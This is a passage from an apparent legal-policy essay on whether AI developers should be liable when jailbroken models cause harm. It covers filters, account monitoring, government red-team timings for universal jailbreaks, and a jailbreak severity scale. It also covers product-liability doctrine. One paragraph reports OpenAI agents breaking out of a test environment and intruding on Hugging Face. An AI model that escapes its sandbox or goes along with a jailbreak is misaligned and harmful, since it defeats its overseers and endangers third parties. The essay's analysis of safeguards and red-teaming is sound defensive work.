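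Filters can even affect work unrelated to the danger. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed to Anthropic's published comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 lost 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that did not involve cybersecurity.

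### Monitoring accounts and verifying users

A filter checks one conversation at a time, usually within seconds. Account monitoring looks for misuse afterwards, so it can't stop the first harmful answer, but it can cut short a long operation like BabidiGhost's on a hosted model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) described a method that Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the system prompts the model to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

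On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the method would flag about 78 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million, along with almost 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would depend heavily on the urgency scores. Zhang and colleagues measured the method against the stronger classifier rather than known crimes, so the figures don't count misuse that both missed. But they report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

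Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised it would keep none, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Some business customers were unhappy. In September, according to The Stack, Anthropic started letting them store the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's systems could still check for misuse. OpenAI had introduced a similar arrangement the month before. This may resolve much of a bank's or hospital's objection, but somebody still has to store the records and protect them from theft.

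Verified access means relaxing the filters for people who can show who they are and why they need help. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public and Mythos, which has looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, to approved organizations. By November 2026 organizations could apply through two verification programs, one for each field, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Verified access reduces over-refusal for a pharmaceutical company with a compliance department. It probably helps a student or an independent security researcher less, because they may have trouble proving a legitimate purpose. It also gives criminals a reason to steal approved users' accounts.

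### Responding to a new jailbreak

Since some jailbreaks will succeed, developers also need to find and block them quickly. Anthropic faced an early test of this with Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. By 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

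The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Legitimate users had lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that this affected routine coding and debugging, which are among the most common uses of such a model.

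This burden on them may have prevented very little harm. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, including competitors', so others could check.

The episode also showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It takes account of how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021.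 A jailbreak that had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but one that leads a model to it today scores 0 because any scanner can find it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reported no evidence of a jailbreak rated critical, the highest level on the company's scale. Anthropic had given the model a wide safety margin, and still considered it more likely than Opus 5 to block harmless requests.

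### Differences between developers and kinds of harm

Companies choose what to test and publish, so outside testing gives a better idea of how their safeguards compare. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had found one for every system they had tested.

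In tests of biological misuse, the experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later, about 40 times as long. They could use a public jailbreak on the earlier model but had to invent their own for the later one. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak rose from about $33 to at least $1,400. A hostile government could easily afford either amount, though the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. Only the first person to find a jailbreak bears this cost, because once someone posts it online, others can use it for free until the developer blocks it.

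This comparison covered only two models, and later releases were not always better protected. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent systems, while others withstood experts for many hours. A model can also be well protected against one kind of misuse and poorly against another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said that jailbreaking a model typically took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

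Developers have good reason to concentrate on biological weapons, which could kill very large numbers of people. But the victims most likely to sue have suffered fraud or intrusions, against which safeguards have tended to be weaker. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for instance, do not cover ordinary fraud and scams, although other safeguards may catch some of them. Both of the institute's data sources predate the cyber filters that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5, so the gap in protection between biology and hacking may have narrowed, at least at Anthropic.

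More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. In a public contest, the institute found that general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in models' resistance to attack. It attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into building and testing its defenses. This may be the institute's most useful finding for a court, because it suggests that weak protection usually reflects a company's choices and not just the limits of the technology.

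### Holding back new models

A developer that doubts its safeguards can also delay a release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Amodei made the announcement in an essay that also set out ideas for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers install and how they test them.

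*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a six-week delay for the company's latest frontier model and may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. In general, pausing a release keeps the public, including criminals, from using a finished model, while delaying training postpones the development of the model's capabilities.

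In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad filters because it did not want to make users wait for better ones, but by November it was willing to make them wait. The commercial cost of waiting is hard to estimate. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the decision to do much damage. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and a smaller company might not be able to afford to leave a finished model unsold.

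A pause by one company also can't keep a capability away from criminals for long. The AI Security Institute points out that building a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time, so less careful developers will eventually offer something similar. It still thinks strong safeguards on the most capable models are worthwhile, because they give potential victims time to prepare before dangerous abilities become widely available.

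## Whether an AI model is a product

A claimant who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the company chose its safeguards carelessly, and most of the evidence for that is inside the company. If the law treats the model as a product, the claimant can instead sue over a defective design. The trial is then about the model itself, so the claimant doesn't need to find out who at the company ignored warnings. But the usual test for a design defect is close to a test of carelessness, so the two claims differ less than they seem to.

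Classifying a model as a product also increases the number of possible defendants. If a patient died after a jailbroken agent shut down a hospital's equipment, the family could sue both the company that built the agent and the developer of its underlying model. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that courts also apply strict product liability to component makers, so a developer might be liable for a defective model even when another company built the finished service.

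The label would do less for BabidiGhost's insurer, which would still face the economic loss rule.

### Product, service or speech

Courts have never agreed on what separates a product from a service. According to Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, courts first drew the line to protect doctors, accountants, architects and other professionals from strict liability, because these people sell their judgment. Courts also ask whether the thing is tangible. One California court defined a product as a physical article that comes out of a manufacturing process and reaches a consumer, and a service as direct human action.

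A hosted model fits neither definition well. It resembles a service because the customer never receives an article. He types a question, and the developer's computers send back an answer from a model that the developer can change at any time. But it also resembles a product because no human exercises judgment over the answer, and millions of customers get the same model, much as every buyer of a particular car gets the same brakes.

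Sharkey would have judges give up both tests and ask what product liability is for. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver who had bought his car from a dealer sue the manufacturer over a defective wheel. Strict liability followed mid-century, once factories were selling goods by the million. Sharkey thinks the law changed each time because a new technology exposed many more people to danger, and that the scale of the harm AI can do justifies calling it a product.

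The history persuasively explains why judges have changed the rules before, but scale is a weaker test of what a product is. An airline's mistake can kill hundreds of people, yet airlines sell a service. Sharkey's more recent paper with Abraham, *Untangling AI Liability*, is also more selective. They argue that treating all AI as a product, treating it all as a service, or giving it all immunity would usually be unworkable, and they want the rule to depend on the application and the type of harm.

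Developers can also argue that a model is not a product because it supplies words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because their complaint was about the ideas in the book, not the paper and binding. A chatbot's written instructions for breaking into a server seem similar to the encyclopedia's contents. But the same court accepted that a navigation chart for pilots can be a product, since pilots use it as a tool, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too. An agent that carries out the break-in itself seems closer to the chart.

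### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on the question came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs Character.AI. The company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot was a service rather than a product.

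In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to go ahead. She treated the chatbot as a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims because the allegations focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Her ruling separated defects in the app from the ideas and expression in it, so Garcia could bring a product claim over the app's failure to confirm users' ages, for example, but not simply over what a character had said to her son.

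Someone harmed through a jailbreak would have to draft the complaint with this distinction in mind. If the hospital patient's family alleged that the model had explained how to disable medical equipment, the developer could reply that an explanation is expression. The family would do better to allege that the developer had left out an output filter, or had let one account send hundreds of suspicious orders without review. Output filters and account monitoring are features of the system, and other developers have built them.

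However, *Garcia* is a weak precedent. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and Conway ruled only on a request to dismiss the case. In July 2025 she refused to let the company appeal the question early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the chatbot was defective.

### The California cases against OpenAI

California's courts could say more about whether an AI model is a product in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), twelve cases against OpenAI that the Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough safety testing.

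The name of the proceeding does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, and in May 2026 National Law Review still listed the distinction between products and services among the issues to be resolved in such cases.

Earlier rulings on social media support both sides. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, was more like a service. Later that year, a federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and instead asked whether each challenged function, such as parental controls or age checks, resembled a product. Safeguards against jailbreaks would probably count as products under her approach, since a filter or an identity check is a separately engineered feature with a safety purpose. A claim about the model's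 training would be harder to fit. As National Law Review points out, nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, whereas a classifier outside the model is a part that somebody designed and could have designed differently.

Even a clear ruling for the California plaintiffs might not help the victims of a jailbreak, because the twelve cases are about harm to users and their families. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal suit in Florida on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, is closer to a jailbreak case because the victim was not the chatbot's user.

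### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from civil claims over content that other people provide. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. A developer might claim the same protection by arguing that the jailbreaker supplied the harmful idea and that the model merely rearranged text that others had written.

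The usual reply to a Section 230 defense is that the model generated the answer. The statute covers only information from someone else, and anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as a provider of it. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute does not protect AI-generated material, but the Court did not decide the point. The defense looks stronger when an assistant has only found and quoted malware from a public website.

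Claimants can also avoid Section 230 by suing over the company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed, which they said encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let them proceed because their claim did not depend on anything another user had posted. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would make clear that the immunity does not cover claims based on generative AI, according to the Benton Institute's *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*.

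The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. A company can rely on its users' right to receive speech, so it doesn't have to show that a chatbot has rights of its own. Judge Conway let Character Technologies make this argument in *Garcia* but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In a misuse case, a developer would argue, roughly, that textbooks describe poisons and software flaws, that the information is true and often useful, and that making a developer pay for supplying it would punish speech.

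Instructions can still lead to liability. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a hired killer had followed a manual called *Hit Man*, and a federal appeals court let his victims' families sue the publisher. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help murderers. A developer that trained its model to refuse such requests has tried to avoid helping them, so *Rice* offers little support for a claim that the developer was merely careless or designed its product badly.

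The claimant would probably argue again that the claim targets the safeguard, not the speech. This only partly works, because an output filter controls which words a user can read, so a legal duty to filter more is a duty to suppress more speech. The developer's speech argument is weakest when an agent has taken an action such as copying an insurer's customer database, which is not speech even if the agent does it by writing commands.

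### Ramakrishnan's doubts and Sharkey's case

Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence suits AI developers better than product liability does, partly because product liability would not cover several kinds of harm from AI models. It traditionally applies to businesses that sell or distribute a product, while a negligence claim does not require a sale. If a thief copies a model from a developer's poorly guarded servers and uses it for attacks, the developer has not distributed anything. The same is true when a model causes harm while a company is using or testing it internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment before they intruded on Hugging Face, and no customer had bought them. Many free releases of open-weight models could also fall outside product liability.

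He also objects that product law concentrates on consumers, while misuse often injures strangers. Courts have dealt with part of this problem by allowing bystanders to sue. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft came loose and the car hit another vehicle. California's highest court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue under strict product liability, reasoning that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a car before they choose it. It is less clear how much bystanders' safety should count when a court judges a product's design. For example, a filter that blocks some harmless coding requests to protect other companies' servers makes the product worse for the customer.

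Ramakrishnan and Sharkey disagree most directly about whether courts should judge the product or the developer's conduct. Sharkey sees it as an advantage that product liability looks at defects in the product rather than "the often-opaque practices of AI developers". Ramakrishnan thinks that distinguishing products from procedures is a source of distortion. His view seems stronger for jailbreaks, because so much of the protection against them depends on the developer's procedures. For example, Anthropic responded to the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 by training a new classifier within weeks. A court that looked only at the model as released would ignore that response.

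Sharkey argues that a manufacturer's duties continue after the sale, so a developer remains responsible for later risks even if it tested its model before release and documented the tests. She relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer of ship equipment could have a duty to warn of asbestos in parts that others had added. She suggests that, by analogy, the maker of an image generator may need to issue warnings or build safeguards once it learns that people are retraining its product to produce sexual images of children.

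The analogy has two weaknesses. First, the equipment in *DeVries* needed the added parts to work as intended, whereas a model works without a jailbreak. Second, a warning could have saved the sailors by leading them to wear masks, but warning a criminal that a model can help him commit crimes could encourage him to use it.

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether liability would lead developers to find and share more information about risks. Sharkey expects that it would, as it has with prescription drugs, where the risk of being sued gives manufacturers a reason to keep testing after approval. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will avoid investigating new risks, or keep quiet about them, because the findings could be used against them in court. His worry applies to negligence as much as to product liability, so it isn't a reason to prefer one to the other. It is one reason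 he wants regulators or neutral experts to check models in advance. Sharkey also wants review before release, modeled on that of the Food and Drug Administration.

The two positions may not be far apart in practice, because Ramakrishnan would borrow a rule from product law. When a product fails in a way that normally indicates a defect, courts sometimes let the jury infer one without proof of what went wrong. He wants negligence law to allow a similar inference of carelessness when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. The claimant could then reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would help claimants most when an agent attacks someone unprompted. It would help less if a criminal had jailbroken the agent first, because the developer would say that the agent did what its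 user wanted.

### How legislation could settle the question

Legislators could make much of this argument unnecessary by declaring that AI is a product. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed to do so nationally in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley asks why AI should be different from a defective toy car that injures a child. The comparison fits a chatbot that harms the child using it. It fits a jailbreak less well, because the user removes a safeguard and then uses the product to harm someone else.

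The bill would cover AI systems generally, not just the most powerful models. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* summarizes the bill's definition of an AI system as software, tools or applications that use algorithms or machine learning to make or assist with decisions. Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court.

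The US Senate bill *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) would make a developer liable for careless design, careless instructions or warnings, breaking an express promise about the product, or selling it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability on the last ground would be strict, so it would apply even to a developer that had "exercised all possible care". A claimant who alleges a defective design must normally show that a reasonable alternative existed, but the bill's cross-references tie this requirement to careless design, and a court would have to decide whether it also limits strict liability.

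The bill would require the product to be reasonably safe when "used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and no developer could plausibly call jailbreaks unforeseeable. Developers would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but this exception would not apply if weak safeguards and someone else's retraining both contributed. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability through their terms of service. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced.

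In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a narrower proposal for the states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The act would make a frontier model a product, even if the developer provides it as a service. To count as frontier, a model must handle at least two kinds of cognitive task and be capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. Courts would apply the state's existing rules on defects, together with a list of factors. One factor is whether refusals and filters were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention, jailbreaking, prompt injection" and the removal of safety training. Matching the rest of the industry would not be a complete defense.

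The institute's bill addresses several of Ramakrishnan's complaints. It treats a company that releases a model's parameters as a manufacturer, and it makes protection against theft of those parameters relevant to whether the model is defective. It also lets courts consider testing, monitoring and incident response when assessing the product. Developers would have to keep records of their tests for at least six years, and a court could hold missing records against them, so they would gain less by not testing. These provisions make a product claim resemble a negligence claim, since a judge would be assessing what the company did.

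Under the bill, a developer could avoid liability as a manufacturer by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm. But an alteration doesn't qualify if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make the alteration possible, and ordinary prompting doesn't qualify either. A jailbreak would therefore almost never provide this defense. The bill would not obviously help the insurer, because it leaves the state's general rules on financial loss in place. It is a template for state legislation and has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it.

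In the fall of 2026 Hawley took a different route, announcing a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would not depend on whether AI is a product. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Hawley still said of AI agents that "they're a product" at a Senate hearing on 30 September, around the time the bill was announced, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

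Every leading developer knows that its agents can hack, so on this account a case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Roll Call describes a more demanding standard, under which companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness means ignoring a known, serious risk, and a developer with substantial but imperfect filters could usually show that it had not done so. Neither account mentions an exception for agents whose safeguards a user has bypassed or removed.

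This proposal could do more for victims like the insurer than a product law would. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims recover some financial losses from a hacker, including the cost of responding to a break-in and restoring data, but it bars suits under it for the negligent design of software. The new bill would have to override that bar before a victim could recover from a developer that was merely careless.

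News reports disagreed about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while Roll Call and LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described plans to do so. Most of the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, wanted Congress to go further and impose strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries from AI-related cyber incidents.

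A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Ramakrishnan thinks product law tends to neglect these third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* called her text draft legislation. Any federal bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

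## Whether a jailbreak vulnerability is a defect

Even if a court accepts that a model is a product, the claimant still has to show that it was defective. A successful jailbreak is not enough to show this, because even good safeguards can sometimes be defeated. American law recognizes three kinds of defect: manufacturing, warning and design. A claim about jailbreaks will nearly always depend on showing a design defect.

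### Why the argument is about design

Ramakrishnan notes that courts generally reserve the manufacturing defect category for flaws in a particular item. A claimant could argue that a jailbroken model has a manufacturing defect because the developer meant it to refuse and it complied, but every copy of the model would have complied with the same prompt. The claim might succeed, making the developer strictly liable, if a technician had mistakenly left one group of servers without an output filter and the attacker reached one of them.

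Warnings are unlikely to help, because the criminal already knows what he wants from the model and his victim never visits the developer's website. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a case about poisoned painkillers, a federal judge in New York also held that manufacturers have no common-law duty to warn that criminals may misuse their products.

The remaining possibility is a design defect. *AI Product Liability* (2026), an account by the law firm K&L Gates of suits over AI applications, lists missing guardrails among the design defects that claimants now allege.

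### Two tests for a defective design

Under the risk-utility test, which most American courts use, a design is defective if the harm a reasonable alternative would have avoided outweighs the burden of adopting it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on culpability in AI systems, connects the test to Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a party is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The resemblance is deliberate. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, published in Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball explains that the American Law Institute, whose guidance many judges follow, moved design defects to this test in 1998, which brought them closer to negligence than to strict liability.

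In a jailbreak case, the jury would compare the model as released with the same model plus a particular safeguard, such as a filter on its answers. The jury would weigh the harm from jailbreaks that the filter would have stopped against the filter's expense, any delay it would have added, and any answers to legitimate questions it would have blocked.

States differ on who has the burden of proof. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once the claimant has shown that the product's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In New York, the claimant has to prove that a safer design was feasible, so a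 developer that would lose in California on evenly balanced evidence would win in New York.

Some states also use the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test works badly for jailbreaks because the user is the criminal, who got more help than he was supposed to and has no complaint. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects, surely rightly, that the relevant expectations were those of the injured people. European law comes closer to his view because it defines a defect by the safety a person is entitled to expect.

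Even if courts considered the victim's expectations, most people do not know how long a filter should withstand an expert's attempts to bypass it. The risk-utility test at least gives the jury risks and benefits to compare.

### The argument for a defect

The claimant's argument has three premises: the developer could foresee the misuse, a safer design was feasible, and its absence caused the harm.

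Foreseeability is the easiest to prove. Leading developers employ people to jailbreak their own models and publish the results. Ramakrishnan points out that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody could anticipate every harmful one, but a claimant shouldn't need to show that the developer foresaw the exact crime, only an obvious category of misuse such as hacking. Companies still contest the point. In its answer to the suit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability*. Lawyers routinely plead such defenses, but it would be hard to maintain that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable.

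Most of the dispute will probably be over the second premise. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which gives the view of defense lawyers, predicts that suits against chatbot companies will depend on evidence of feasible alternative designs. Claimants in the suicide cases have proposed hard refusals on self-harm and a chatbot that ends the conversation in a crisis, and they allege that companies had such features and removed them for business reasons. If a developer removed a safeguard against jailbreaks for such reasons, it can hardly call that safeguard infeasible. A safeguard in a rival's product is nearly as strong evidence of feasibility. *Operational Agency* argues that the availability of a safer architecture, such as a filter trained on examples of attacks, is itself evidence of a defect. The AI Security Institute's finding that robustness depends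 mostly on a company's effort supports this argument.

The alternative has to be a design, though, and some safeguards are not designs. If an employee ignored a warning about a suspicious account, redesigning the model would not have helped. Ramakrishnan describes a harder case, in which a separate monitoring model reads the output of all of a company's other models but never sends anything back to them. If it misses an attack, a court might decide that the monitor was not part of the product the company sold. The claimant would then have to rely on negligence because of an engineering detail unrelated to how well anyone was protected.

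To prove causation, the claimant must show that the missing safeguard would have stopped this attacker. Weil thinks this is so hard with opaque AI models that it is a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for instance, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Jailbreak cases may also allow a direct test that most product cases do not. If the developer kept the attacker's conversations, an expert could run them through the omitted filter and see which it blocks. The result would be informative but not conclusive, because a blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again.

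### The developer's objections

Developers will reply that every model can be jailbroken. That defeats a claim based on the vulnerability alone, because the risk-utility test compares a product with an alternative, and no alternative is immune. A claimant who identifies a better filter can still meet the argument. Makers of other safety features accept this distinction when it helps their case. In argument before the Texas Supreme Court, recorded in Texas Courts' *BIC Pen Corporation vs. Carter*, a lawyer for the lighter company BIC said that a significant percentage of children under five are expected to be able to work a child-resistant lighter. A court can accept that such a lighter won't stop every child and still ask how resistant it should have been.

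Another objection is that stronger filters turn away legitimate users. Courts count this as a disadvantage of the alternative design. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required tamper-resistant packaging for medicines in 1982, it urged companies not to make packages that people with arthritis couldn't open. But refusals seldom lead to lawsuits, so the harm they do is easy to overlook in court. Ramakrishnan considers a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay damages whenever someone used an answer to harm himself, it would probably make the model refuse far too often, and the people who went without answers would not be in court to object. A jury that has just heard from an injured family could easily overlook those people too.

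The most difficult objection is that the dangerous capability may be what customers want. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Another is a model that sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. It would be odd to call either model defective because it teaches programming or sends email well.

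Sometimes the developer can restrict a capability without removing it, for example by checking the identity of people who want help with exploits. The alleged defect is then the missing check, not the model's ability to write exploits. But if no safeguard can separate the good requests from the bad, the only safer design is a less capable model. Courts rarely find a product defective when no safer version of it is available, unless the product also has very little social value. That exception would cover a tool built for writing ransomware, but not a programming assistant.

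### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to release a model, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that somebody will jailbreak it and do $1 billion of damage to hospitals and power stations. An extra safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, reducing the expected harm from $20 million a year to $5 million. The safeguard would cost $4 million in computing and would wrongly refuse requests worth another $4 million to the people who made them. Because the $15 million reduction in expected harm exceeds the $8 million total cost, a model without the safeguard looks defective.

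If half of these attacks would have happened without the model, because the attackers would have used a different one or written the code themselves, the safeguard saves only $7.5 million. That is $500,000 less than it costs, so leaving it out looks reasonable. The safeguard costs more than it saves once that share passes about 47 percent. Nobody can measure the share to within a few points, so the outcome might depend on which side has the burden of proof.

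The claimant's expert would dispute the developer's cost figures. Anthropic's newest filter needed only 3.5 percent of the computing power of the design it replaced. With the same improvement, computing in this example would cost $140,000, and the safeguard would be worth having even if half the attacks would have happened anyway. But California's instruction tells the jury to consider what was feasible at the time of manufacture, so a cheaper filter is weak evidence that a model released before the filter was invented was defective.

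The developer's argument also leads to an uncomfortable result if three companies each sell a poorly protected model. Each can say that the attacker would have used one of the other two. None of the three models is then defective, even though the attack would have failed if all three companies had installed the safeguard. A court could refuse to count a substitute that has the same flaw, but it would then hold a company liable for omitting a safeguard that might have prevented very little on its own. That still seems the better choice, because otherwise an industry could lower the legal standard by being collectively careless, but it departs from a strict cost-benefit analysis.

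### Sealed medicine and child-resistant lighters

The closest precedents concern ordinary products that third parties misused. In February 1986, Diane Elsroth took two Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules for a headache and died of cyanide poisoning. Someone had apparently bought or stolen the package, poisoned some of the capsules, resealed it and returned it to a grocery store's shelf. Her boyfriend, who opened the package, noticed nothing wrong. After similar murders in Chicago in 1982, the manufacturer, McNeil, had started using three barriers: a glued box, a shrink seal around the cap and a foil seal over the mouth of the bottle.

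Elsroth's estate argued that the packaging was defective. Judge Goettel dismissed the claim without a trial. He accepted the FDA's view that "tamper-proof packaging is not possible" and noted that the estate had offered no evidence of a better design. He wrote that he could have understood the argument if McNeil had done nothing more than glue the box shut.

The estate also had a more promising claim, that McNeil could have sold solid tablets, which are harder to poison than capsules. Goettel rejected this too, partly because anyone skilled enough to get through three seals could probably have poisoned a tablet. The same reasoning reversed the result in the invented example. Goettel also held that drug makers have no duty to design against criminal tampering, which raises the separate question of when another person's crime relieves a company of responsibility.

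This opinion would be very useful to a developer with several layers of up-to-date filters, but the developer would have to address two differences. First, Goettel was considering what he called isolated incidents, whereas AI-assisted attacks are frequent and increasing. Second, McNeil had followed a federal packaging rule, and Goettel treated this as relevant to whether its design was reasonable.

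In *Kathleen Price v. BIC Corporation*, Justice Horton (1997), writing for New Hampshire's highest court, reached a different result. In November 1991 a three-year-old boy started a fire, allegedly with a BIC lighter, that severely burned his 17-month-old brother. The packaging told buyers to keep the lighter away from children. BIC knew children could start fires with its lighters, and it could have added known child-resistant features without much effect on cost or performance. It argued that it made lighters for adults, who could see the danger.

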